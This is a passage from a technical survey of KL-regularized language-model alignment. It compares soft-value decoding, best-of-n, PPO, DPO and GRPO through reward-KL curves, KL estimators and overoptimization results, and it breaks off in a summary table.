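V is the ideal scorer, known as the soft value. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the decoder rescales the probabilities. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *Q♯* by working backwards from the end of the response. This calculation is usually recursive, but for language models it reduces to a single average because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix.

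The soft value of a prefix is the reward it can lead to if steering continues, minus the KL penalty for that steering. It lies between the average reward of the prefix's completions and the highest reward among them, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small.

### Scoring by average reward

Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer predicts average reward instead. This is optimal for choosing a single token if the rest of the response is then sampled from the reference policy. But the decoder also steers the later tokens, so when a prefix can lead to different rewards, it can favor continuations with higher ones.

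Suppose β is 0.25 and the reference policy is equally likely to start with either of two prefixes. The first always leads to a reward of 0.5. The second leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 0.5, so a mean-reward scorer gives them the same score. Their soft values are 0.50 and 0.83, so the optimal policy is more likely to start with the second by a factor of exp(0.33/0.25), or about 3.8.

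| | First prefix, reward 0.5 | Second prefix, reward 1 | Second prefix, reward 0 | KL from π_ref | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Soft-value scorer | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Mean-reward scorer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The mean-reward scorer's policy has less than half the KL of the tilted policy at the same β, so a fair comparison needs a weaker tilt. The tilted policy with a KL of 0.30 nats has an expected reward of 0.77, and the mean-reward scorer's policy is about 0.06 nats from it.

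The two scorers give nearly the same values when β is large relative to the spread of rewards, because the soft value is then close to the average reward plus the reward variance divided by 2β. At a β of 1, the optimum weights the second prefix more heavily by a factor of only 1.13. The error from using average reward is therefore small at small KL budgets and larger at large ones.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the error persists however small β becomes. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so its mean reward is 0.05. As β shrinks, mean-reward decoding converges to the left branch and a reward of 0.1, while the optimum converges to the right branch and a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues add that the optimum has the lower KL if the left branch is much rarer than the right, but their calculation counts only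 the choice of branch. Picking the 5% continuation adds log 20 = 3.0 nats, so the claim holds only if the left branch is more than 20 times rarer than the right.

They also compared the two kinds of scorer on grade-school math problems, with Llama 3 8B as the reference policy. Soft-value decoding solved 78.4% of the problems at a KL of 2.65 nats, and mean-reward decoding solved 77.8% at 6.39 nats. The reference policy alone solved 69.1%. The scorers also differed in their training data and loss function, so the soft value may not account for the whole difference in KL.

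A soft value is harder to learn than an average because a few rare, excellent completions can dominate it. Zhou and colleagues' scorer predicts the whole distribution of rewards, which determines the soft value for any β. If the reward is only 0 or 1, that distribution depends only on the probability of success p, which a mean-reward scorer already predicts. The soft value is then β · log(1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)), so a developer could correct the decoder without retraining the scorer.

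For some tasks, even a mean-reward scorer gets closer to the optimum than methods that update the weights. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to find a path through a star-shaped graph, and it learned to pick an arm at random and follow it to the end. With five arms, it is right 20% of the time, so a policy that always chose correctly would have a KL divergence of only log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats from this model. Both kinds of controlled decoding were almost perfect on new graphs. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better than random choice, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths.

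### Choosing whole blocks

Blockwise decoding samples K candidates for each block and keeps the one the prefix scorer rates highest. Mudgal and colleagues bound its KL by the number of blocks times (log K − (K−1)/K). With K = 4 and blocks of 32 tokens, a 256-token response has eight blocks, so the bound is 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for ordinary best-of-4.

Blockwise selection spreads the KL evenly over the response even when the reward depends on only a small part of it. Suppose only one of the eight blocks affects the reward. A perfect scorer would give all candidates for the other seven equal scores, and choosing randomly among them would add no KL. But a learned scorer almost never gives exact ties, so small errors determine which candidates are chosen for those seven blocks, adding about 4.5 nats of KL without increasing the reward. The tilted policy would leave the distribution of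 those blocks unchanged. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that the blockwise method isn't designed to solve the RLHF objective for whole responses.

### How scorer errors build up

A scorer can be nearly right about every prefix and still produce a poor policy. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, responses consist of the letters a, b and c, and any response containing c is worthless. The best policy picks a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer overestimates exp(V/β) by 10% whenever the latest letter is a. The decoder then picks a 52.4% of the time. This adds only about 0.001 nats of KL divergence from the best policy per letter, but 0.57 nats over 500 letters. At that length, the two policies' probabilities for some events differ by about 0.4.

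In a second example, the scorer's values are correct but come one token late, so every candidate for the next token gets the same score. The scores cancel when the decoder rescales the probabilities, leaving the reference policy unchanged.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two policies' probabilities for any event differ by at most e^(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed squared errors in V/β, where B is the largest possible size of r/β. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the typical error in V/β is 0.005 per token, the bound is about 0.41 for a 500-token response. At a β of 0.25, e^(2B)/2 rises from 3.7 to about 1,500, which makes the bound useless.

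The factor is large to account for a mismatch between the text the scorer is trained on and the text it scores during decoding. The theorem measures errors on text from the reference policy, but a strongly steered decoder produces prefixes that the reference policy rarely writes. Zhou and colleagues reduce the mismatch by training the scorer on responses that the current steered policy starts and the reference policy finishes.

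Errors don't build up if the scorer gives the exact soft values of some other reward. The decoder then samples exactly from the tilted policy for that reward, and the only error comes from the difference between the two rewards. A network that learns a separate score for each prefix is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes backtracking as a remedy. At each step, its algorithm either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities set by the scorer and the reference policy. If the true reward of finished responses is available and the scorer's relative errors are bounded, the distribution of finished responses converges to the tilted policy despite those errors. The number of steps needed to guarantee this grows with the cube of the response's length, or with the square in a refined version. When a small language model wrote Python tests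 this way, the distribution of test lengths was closer to the target than under ordinary tokenwise decoding, but the distribution of data types was not.

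## Whether equal KL means equal optimization

In 2022 Gao and colleagues wrote that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" across algorithms. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can increase KL without raising the score, while a small, targeted change can transform behavior and add little KL. If so, a gap between two methods at equal KL may only reflect which kinds of changes each method's KL comes from.

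### How KL and reward come apart

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time and, independently of that, opens 5% of its answers with "Sure". The reward depends only on correctness. A policy that is correct 90% of the time and leaves the openings unchanged has a KL of 0.37 nats. A second policy is just as accurate, so it earns the same reward, but it always opens with "Sure". This adds log 20 = 3.00 nats, which brings its KL to 3.36. No tilted policy can reach that KL, since one that always answers correctly has a KL of only 0.69 nats.

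The KL between two policies always equals the KL between their distributions of reward, plus the average KL between their distributions over responses that earn the same reward. The second term is zero for the tilted policy, because tilting multiplies the probabilities of equally good responses by the same factor. Training can make this term large, since an update that favors one good answer also favors that answer's style.

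Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an extreme case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference policy, Llama 2 Chat. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied the reference policy would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by only 0.026.

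Important changes can also require little KL. If the reference policy agrees to a certain request half the time, a policy that always agrees needs only 0.69 nats, whether the request is for a recipe or for malware. Kwa and colleagues proved that when reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can raise average reward with almost no KL. Suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t². A policy whose responses score above 10,000 one time in 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10, at a KL of about 0.01 nats. One whose responses score above a million one time in 100,000 also raises it by at least 10, at a KL of 0.00015 nats. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, however, and they proved that with light tails a small KL allows only a small gain.

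### The best-of-n formula is an upper bound

Some unfair comparisons come from incorrect KL values. Researchers usually calculate the KL of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound.

If each draw gets a random position within the range of quantiles that its response occupies, and the highest position wins, the KL of the winning position is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Merging many positions into one response can't raise KL, so the KL of the response is at most this value. The same argument covers different responses with equal rewards if the system breaks ties at random. With two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000.

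This error can make an optimal method look poor. Suppose a checker passes 1% of the reference policy's responses, and the system uses best-of-4 with random tie-breaking:

| Policy | KL from the formula | True KL | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 0.025 | 3.9% |
| Tilted policy matched to the formula | | 0.636 | 26% |
| Tilted policy matched to the true KL | | 0.025 | 3.9% |

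A researcher who trusted the formula would compare 3.9% with 26%, divide the gap by the second policy's β of 0.28, and conclude that best-of-4 is about 0.79 nats from the optimum. But at equal true KL, best-of-4 and the tilted policy are identical.

The formula is usually close for open-ended answers. If rewards never tie and no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.024 nats for n = 4 and δ = 0.001. The same guarantee at n = 1,000 would require a δ of about one in 100 million. They also propose an estimator based on the returned response's probability under the reference policy. For Gemma 9B, it was much more accurate than the formula on prompts with short, predictable answers. It corrects for repeated responses but not for reward ties between different ones. With a pass-or-fail checker, the reference policy's pass rate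 is enough to calculate the true KL.

The formula can only overstate KL, so any error it introduces into published curves makes best-of-n look worse. Gao et al. and Mudgal et al. both use the formula in their curves.

For soft best-of-n, too, a bound on the KL can be far above the true value. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that depends only on n, β and the range of rewards. As n grows, the bound approaches the range divided by β, which is 12 nats for rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 1/12. But if half of the reference policy's responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the true KL is below 0.70 nats.

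*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates the KL of soft best-of-n as log n minus the entropy of the probabilities with which the method picks among its n draws. On average, this estimate is at least the true KL of soft best-of-n and at most 0.69 nats above the KL of the tilted policy with the same β. The paper also proves that soft best-of-n never has a higher KL than that tilted policy. Two methods with the same β can therefore have different KLs.

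### Prompts, tokens and sampling error

Papers normally average KL over prompts, so a reported KL of 1 nat can mean 1 nat on every prompt, or 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. In the second case, a typical density ratio on the affected prompts is about 22,000. The average also depends on which prompts the researchers chose, so the same model can have different KLs in two papers.

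A budget can apply to the average or to each prompt separately. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* sets a limit for every prompt, which can give each prompt its own β. The usual RLHF objective has one β for all prompts. Suppose the reference policy is right 50% of the time on easy prompts and 1% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The best policies for the two kinds of budget are:

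| Budget | Right on easy prompts | Right on hard prompts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nats on each prompt | 86.6% | 15.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.3 nats on average | 92.5% | 11.1% | 51.8% |

Both policies have an average KL of 0.3 nats, and each is optimal for its own kind of budget.

Two methods can have the same KL per token but very different KL per response if one writes much longer answers. The KL of a response is the sum, over its tokens, of the KL between the next-token distributions of the aligned policy and the reference model, averaged over text that the aligned policy writes (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). At 0.01 nats per token, 50-token responses have a KL of 0.5 nats and 500-token responses have a KL of 5 nats.

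Sampling adds another source of error. The standard estimate of KL from sampled log-ratios is right on average, but individual log-ratios can be negative, so a small sample can give a negative estimate. A popular alternative prevents this by adding π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. Amini and colleagues' estimator also avoids negative values, by adding up the exact KL between the next-token distributions at each point in a sampled response.

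They compared the three on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts:

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation, 1 sample per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Popular alternative | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| Exact next-token KL | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The popular alternative did badly because the samples occasionally included negative reviews that were far more likely under the reference policy than under the trained one, which made the added ratio enormous.

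The choice of estimator can change the trained policy too. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the standard estimator in the KL penalty and 18 with their own, using β values between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with their estimator. One algorithm can therefore have different reward-KL curves depending on which estimator the penalty uses.

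### Other measures of change

Policies that match on KL can differ on every other measure. The table compares three policies with a KL of 0.64 nats when reward is uniform:

| Measure | Best-of-4 | Tilted policy | Random choice from the top 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π \|\| π_ref) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| KL(π_ref \|\| π) | 1.61 | 0.86 | infinite |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.29 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
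| Largest density ratio | 4.00 | 4.95 | 1.89 |
| Win rate | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |

With the reference policy first, best-of-4 has moved almost twice as far as the tilted policy, because it almost never returns the worst responses.

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another common scale because reinforcement learning and best-of-n both maximize it. Irrelevant changes, such as the "Sure" opening, don't affect it. But DPO has no separate proxy reward, and scores from two reward models may not be on the same scale. Win rate avoids this problem but flattens out near 100%. If responses never tie, going from best-of-99 to best-of-999 raises the win rate only from 99% to 99.9%, while KL rises from 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

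Chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio over the aligned policy's responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to responses that used to be rare. If 1% of a policy's responses have a density ratio of 22,000, they add about 0.1 to KL but 220 to chi-squared divergence.

This sensitivity makes it possible to guarantee a gain in gold reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of ρ over the reference policy's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

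gold gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the proxy reward is normally distributed. Best-of-4 then has a proxy gain of 1.03, so its gold gain is at least 0.59. For best-of-64, χ² is about 31 and the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the two divergences as penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. With the best penalty strength for each, the median gold reward was 16.94 with chi-squared divergence and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27) and far smaller than the effect of removing the penalty.

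Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularization is too weak to stop offline methods from overfitting. They changed one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty.

Replacing KL with another divergence also changes which policy is optimal. With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal density ratio rises linearly with reward above a cutoff, rather than exponentially as it does with KL. Best-of-2 has this linear form because its density ratio is 2u, where u is the response's quantile. It therefore has the highest possible win rate for its chi-squared divergence, but slightly less than the highest possible for its KL.

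### Whether best-of-n is optimal

The choice of measure also led to a dispute over best-of-n. Both sides study a system that draws n responses and picks one using an imperfect reward model. They compare the result with a good target policy and account for the reference policy's coverage of the target's responses.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a method's expected gold reward falls short of a target policy's. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the target policy's average density ratio to the reference policy, where a lower C means better coverage. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √C · ε. For best-of-n, the shortfall has one part of about C/n, from not drawing a good enough response, and another of about √n · ε, from picking responses that the reward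 model overrates. Raising n shrinks the first part but increases the second. Even at the best n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01, this is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the lower bound, ignoring constants and the effect of C.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that sets the number of draws and the strength of a chi-squared penalty separately. It reaches the lower bound up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. They add that the KL-regularized optimum, the tilted policy, can also miss the bound whatever the value of β. By this standard, a method can reproduce the tilted policy perfectly without making the best use of an imperfect reward model.

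Sriraman and Block prefer win rate to expected reward. They also object to measuring the reward model's error by squared error, because multiplying its scores by 10 changes the squared error but not the response best-of-n returns. They instead measure how often the reward model misranks two random responses from the reference policy. Under this error measure, a well-tuned best-of-n has optimal win rate up to a logarithmic factor. The results for expected reward differ because their worst cases involve rare responses with large scoring errors, which can greatly reduce expected reward but hardly affect win rate.

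The two results don't contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal when rewards are binary (right or wrong). To correct for too large an n, Sriraman and Block pick at random from a fixed top share of the draws. This method is close to the policy in the table's last column, which has the lowest win rate for its KL, yet it is optimal under their measure of coverage. They also prove that the chi-squared method can fall short of the target on win rate by any multiple of their own method's shortfall.

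Which result is more useful depends on whether it matters how bad a failure is. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as one loss each. Expected reward is the better standard when rare failures are very harmful, if developers can quantify the harm.

### What KL still measures

Measured properly, KL still gives a policy's exact distance from the tilted policy. At equal KL, that distance is the reward gap divided by β. The same identity also provides a comparison at equal reward. If a policy π and a tilted policy π* earn the same expected proxy reward, then

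KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − KL(π* || π_ref)

A policy's extra KL is exactly its distance from the tilted policy with the same accuracy, and it can be calculated without β. The policy that always opens with "Sure" is 3.00 nats from that tilted policy, which is the KL added by its opening. KL that doesn't raise the reward still makes the policies different, even if the difference is harmless.

This comparison requires an accurate KL over whole responses, with the aligned policy as the first argument and the same prompts throughout. An error of half a nat in a policy's KL shifts its estimated distance from the tilted policy by the same amount. That is much more than the actual distance for best-of-4, which is 0.02 to 0.11 nats when rewards are uniform or normal.

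Gao and colleagues are right that KL doesn't measure the amount of optimization, but their finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n is evidence against convergence. Suppose the two methods start from the same reference policy and reach the same proxy reward. The tilted policy that reaches that reward uses no more KL than best-of-n, so reinforcement learning's distance from it is at least reinforcement learning's KL minus best-of-n's. The best-of-n formula is safe to use here because overstating best-of-n's KL can only lower this bound.

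## What measured reward-KL curves show

Measured curves of proxy reward against KL differ between methods. They would coincide if all five methods reached the tilted policy. The method with the highest reward at a given KL also varies between experiments.

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A tilted policy with a KL of K nats then raises the average reward by σ√(2K), and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that no policy with that budget can gain more. The slope of this curve is β = σ/√(2K). Dividing the reward gap by β, as before, shows that a policy with the same budget that misses a fraction f of the best possible gain is 2Kf nats from the tilted policy. Missing 5% of the gain therefore means a distance of 0.1 nats at a budget of 1 nat and 1 nat at a budget of 10 nats.

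### Best-of-n and PPO on the same proxy

In 2022, Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters and optimized it against each of their proxies, once with best-of-n and once with PPO. They calculated best-of-n's KL from the formula and tracked PPO's KL during training, with no KL penalty. They then fitted gold reward as a function of d = √KL:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

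PPO: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. A larger α makes gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak at a lower KL. Under these formulas, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. It falls back to the reference policy's level at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for PPO.

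Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be accurate near the reference policy, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. For PPO, one value of α worked for every proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so gold reward peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value.

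PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to raise gold reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall. PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under both methods, proxy reward eventually rose about in proportion to d, the square root of KL, as on the optimal curve for normally distributed rewards. If PPO's slope was half the optimal one, it needed four times the KL for the same proxy reward. A PPO policy at 20 nats would then be 15 nats from the tilted policy with the same proxy reward.

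Best-of-n's gold reward rises faster with KL than PPO's but also turns down faster, so the two fitted curves must eventually cross. Beyond the crossing, PPO has the higher gold reward at equal KL because it has done less optimization.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, but their curves still differed. PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did. Two policies with equal proxy reward and different gold reward can't be the same policy, so the methods don't converge when matched on proxy reward either.

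Some of PPO's shortfall came from how it was run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that adding a KL penalty raised PPO's proxy reward at each KL, so the runs without a penalty were below the optimal curve. The penalty did not measurably change gold reward at each KL. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults.

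### DPO and PPO on a known reward

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in 2023 on a task where the true reward was available. They trained GPT-2 Large to complete movie reviews from their openings with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The classifier also labeled pairs of reviews from the reference policy to create the preference data. The 22 training runs covered PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, DPO with β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and simpler baselines. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL over whole responses, calculated as the sum of the next-token KLs.

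DPO earned the highest reward at every KL. It even beat PPO-GT, a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score. This second result is more informative because ordinary PPO trains on a learned reward model, so errors in that model could explain a low true reward. They can't explain PPO-GT's lower reward, since it trained on the true reward. PPO-GT was below the optimal curve for that reward by at least its gap to DPO.

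DPO got closer to the optimal curve than PPO did, but this doesn't show that it reached the tilted policy. The classifier always marked the more positive review as the winner, so the labels recorded which review ranked higher but not by how much. With labels like these, DPO's loss has no minimum at a finite log-ratio, so it doesn't exactly target the optimal curve, and the resulting policy depends on when training stops.

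Rafailov and colleagues also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO 57%. They didn't match KL here, and the sampling temperature makes matching it harder. Both figures are for temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. The policy then gives only one response per prompt, and its KL is −log π_ref of that response. For a 50-token summary whose tokens each have a reference probability of 0.5, that is about 35 nats, regardless of the KL measured during training. At high temperatures PPO fell to the level of the untuned model, while DPO lost much less, so the gap between them depends on temperature, which isn't part of either training objective.

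A simpler baseline in the same experiment, fine-tuning on the winning summaries, barely improved on the starting model. If the pairs had come from the reference policy and the better summary had always won, a model that imitated the winners perfectly would match best-of-2, which is only 0.19 nats from the reference policy. One would expect only small gains from so small a KL budget.

### Controlled decoding, best-of-n and trained policies below 10 nats

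Mudgal and colleagues made the widest of these comparisons. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to compare tokenwise and blockwise controlled decoding with best-of-n, PPO, DPO and IPO. They measured KL from samples for the trained policies and tokenwise decoding, and used upper-bound formulas for best-of-n and blockwise decoding. They used online versions of DPO and IPO, which sampled two responses from the current policy and compared their rewards.

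In the first task the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, so there was no learned reward model to introduce errors. Best-of-n and the better of two blockwise decoders had the same reward-KL curve, which was the highest. Tokenwise decoding came next, above PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise decoding with 6 candidates per block gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50. This is consistent with the formulas if responses had about three blocks, since three selections among 6 add up to 2.9 nats of KL, the same as one selection among 50.

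The vertical axis of this plot is average length, though, while the methods optimized average log length. The two can rank policies differently. A policy that writes 10 tokens half the time and 1,000 tokens otherwise has an average length of 505, compared with 400 for one that always writes 400, but its average log length is that of a 100-token response. PPO optimizes average log length, whereas best-of-n returns the longest of its n samples under either score. Best-of-n could therefore beat even a perfectly trained PPO policy on this plot. The mismatch may be small in practice, but it means the gaps can't be converted exactly into distances.

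In the second task, a reward model scored how helpful and harmless a reply was, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the results. Best-of-n again had the highest win rate at each KL. Blockwise decoding came second, and tokenwise decoding lost its lead over the trained policies. A likely cause is the lower accuracy of the prefix scorers. On held-out pairs of complete replies, they picked the preferred one about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that best-of-n used. In a third task, summarization, best-of-n ranked first, followed by blockwise decoding and then IPO.

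Errors in the KL formula can't explain best-of-n's lead, since they only make its curve look worse. Mudgal and colleagues add that PPO, DPO and IPO lost even though measuring KL over whole responses favors them, because they optimize exactly that trade-off between reward and KL. They also cite the 2023 DPO paper as another case in which best-of-n beat PPO at equal KL, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the results they point to are win rates in dialogue, with no KL axis.

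They also applied blockwise decoding to a model already trained with DPO. With 8 candidates per block, the combination did as well as blockwise decoding alone did with 32, or slightly better at higher KLs. They estimated its KL at about 5 nats, 2.5 from each stage. The true KL could be higher, because when both stages favor the same responses, the total KL is more than the sum of the KLs of each stage. It could also be lower if the blockwise bound is loose.

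### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO's curve falls instead of leveling off, even though DPO has no separate proxy for a policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin between its log-ratios is large enough. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

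For DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With large KL budgets, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the training data, and further training raised KL while lowering the win rate. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO ended at a lower KL for the same β, and its win rate fell less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B models trained on a dialogue dataset, win rate showed a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC.

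They fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO formula to these win rates and found that its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. Because the best-of-n formula is also quadratic in d, these fits don't show whether offline methods follow the PPO law or the best-of-n law. The win rates are also noisy. Each comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error near 50% is about 3 percentage points.

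Model size had a much larger effect in DPO than in the PPO experiments. The 1B model drifted to much higher KLs than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. With PPO, Gao and colleagues had found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The results probably differ because his team kept the proxy reward model fixed while changing the policy's size, whereas in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging it improves both. Larger proxies had also made PPO more robust.

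Neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy at ranking the pairs predicted its win rate. Among models of the same size trained with the same loss, neither measure was visibly related to win rate. A developer therefore can't tell from DPO's training statistics which side of the peak a model is on.

### Length as a use of the budget

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much of the change in these 2024 models was due to response length. For each model, they sampled responses to held-out prompts and regressed log(π/π_ref), each response's contribution to KL, on its number of tokens. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models than in larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

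Penalizing length during training changed the curve but did not remove the hump, and it may have made the overoptimization worse. At small KL budgets, models trained with a length penalty had lower win rates than those trained without one.

Correcting for response length can also reverse a ranking. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares ε-DPO, its variant of DPO, with TR-DPO, which keeps moving the reference policy towards the current policy during training. With Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, the two versions of TR-DPO won 47.2% and 46.8% of comparisons, and ε-DPO won 44.9%. After the benchmark's length adjustment, ε-DPO led with 46.4%, and the two versions of TR-DPO fell to 42.8% and 43.5%. Two policies can therefore have similar win rates even if one wins partly by writing longer responses.

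### Later comparisons

Lee and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL, using Gemma 2 2B, four initial values of β per method and an automatic judge. ε-DPO raises or lowers β for each training pair, depending on whether a slightly different value would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly. TR-DPO used more KL than either DPO or ε-DPO, and at the same KL it did not reach ε-DPO's win rate. The extra KL is unsurprising because TR-DPO's reference moves during training, so its loss penalizes distance from a recent policy, while the plot measures distance from the original one. The gap in win rate is still notable because it shows that two versions of DPO trained on the same pairs can follow different curves despite sharing a loss function.

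Two papers from 2026 include group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on dialogue prompts with an automatic reward model and three random seeds. GRPO, run without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, earned competitive rewards but reached 2.1 times the KL of PPO. On the optimal curve for normally distributed rewards, 2.1 times the KL should bring 1.45 times the gain, so GRPO was further below the optimum than PPO if its gain was less than 1.45 times PPO's.

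GRPO's KL rose from about 0.25 at the first iteration to 0.74 at the 400th, which the paper calls a textbook sign of overoptimization. Rising KL alone doesn't establish overoptimization, because KL also rises during useful training. The starting value is also odd, because KL should be zero before the policy moves away from the reference. Either the first update was large or the estimate has an offset. DPO had the lowest KL, 0.079, but it has no reward value to plot because it collects no rewards during training. Scoring samples from the finished DPO model would have provided one, as in the 2023 sentiment experiment.

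*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used the same prompts and checker, and the same number of sampled responses on two of the three prompt sets. GRPO was more accurate by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Three rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

With a right-or-wrong checker, exact filtering would produce a policy that is always right on the training prompts, so the gap must come from learning and generalization, not from the filter's target. But matching prompts and samples does not match KL. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 61% takes as little as 0.02 nats, so GRPO could have gained its lead by moving only slightly further from the reference policy. The experiment shows that GRPO used the same data better on one task and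 one model, but it does not show whether GRPO would have done so at equal KL.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, comes closest to comparing a method with the optimum, since it applied best-of-n and exact tilting to the same pools of 8,192 responses. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The curves for the two methods look almost the same. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a formula based on the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. The formula describes how the peak grows as the proxy gets more training data, with each method tuned to its own best strength. These fits don't show whether the peaks were equally high or came at the same KL, and the appendix doesn't compare reward at matched KL either.

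### Why the rankings conflict

Three papers compared trained policies with another kind of method, or DPO with PPO, at measured KL. The table shows the order that they found in four experiments:

| Experiment | Score on the vertical axis | Order at equal KL, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Gold reward model | Best-of-n, PPO (reversed at large budgets) |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | True sentiment reward | Offline DPO, PPO |
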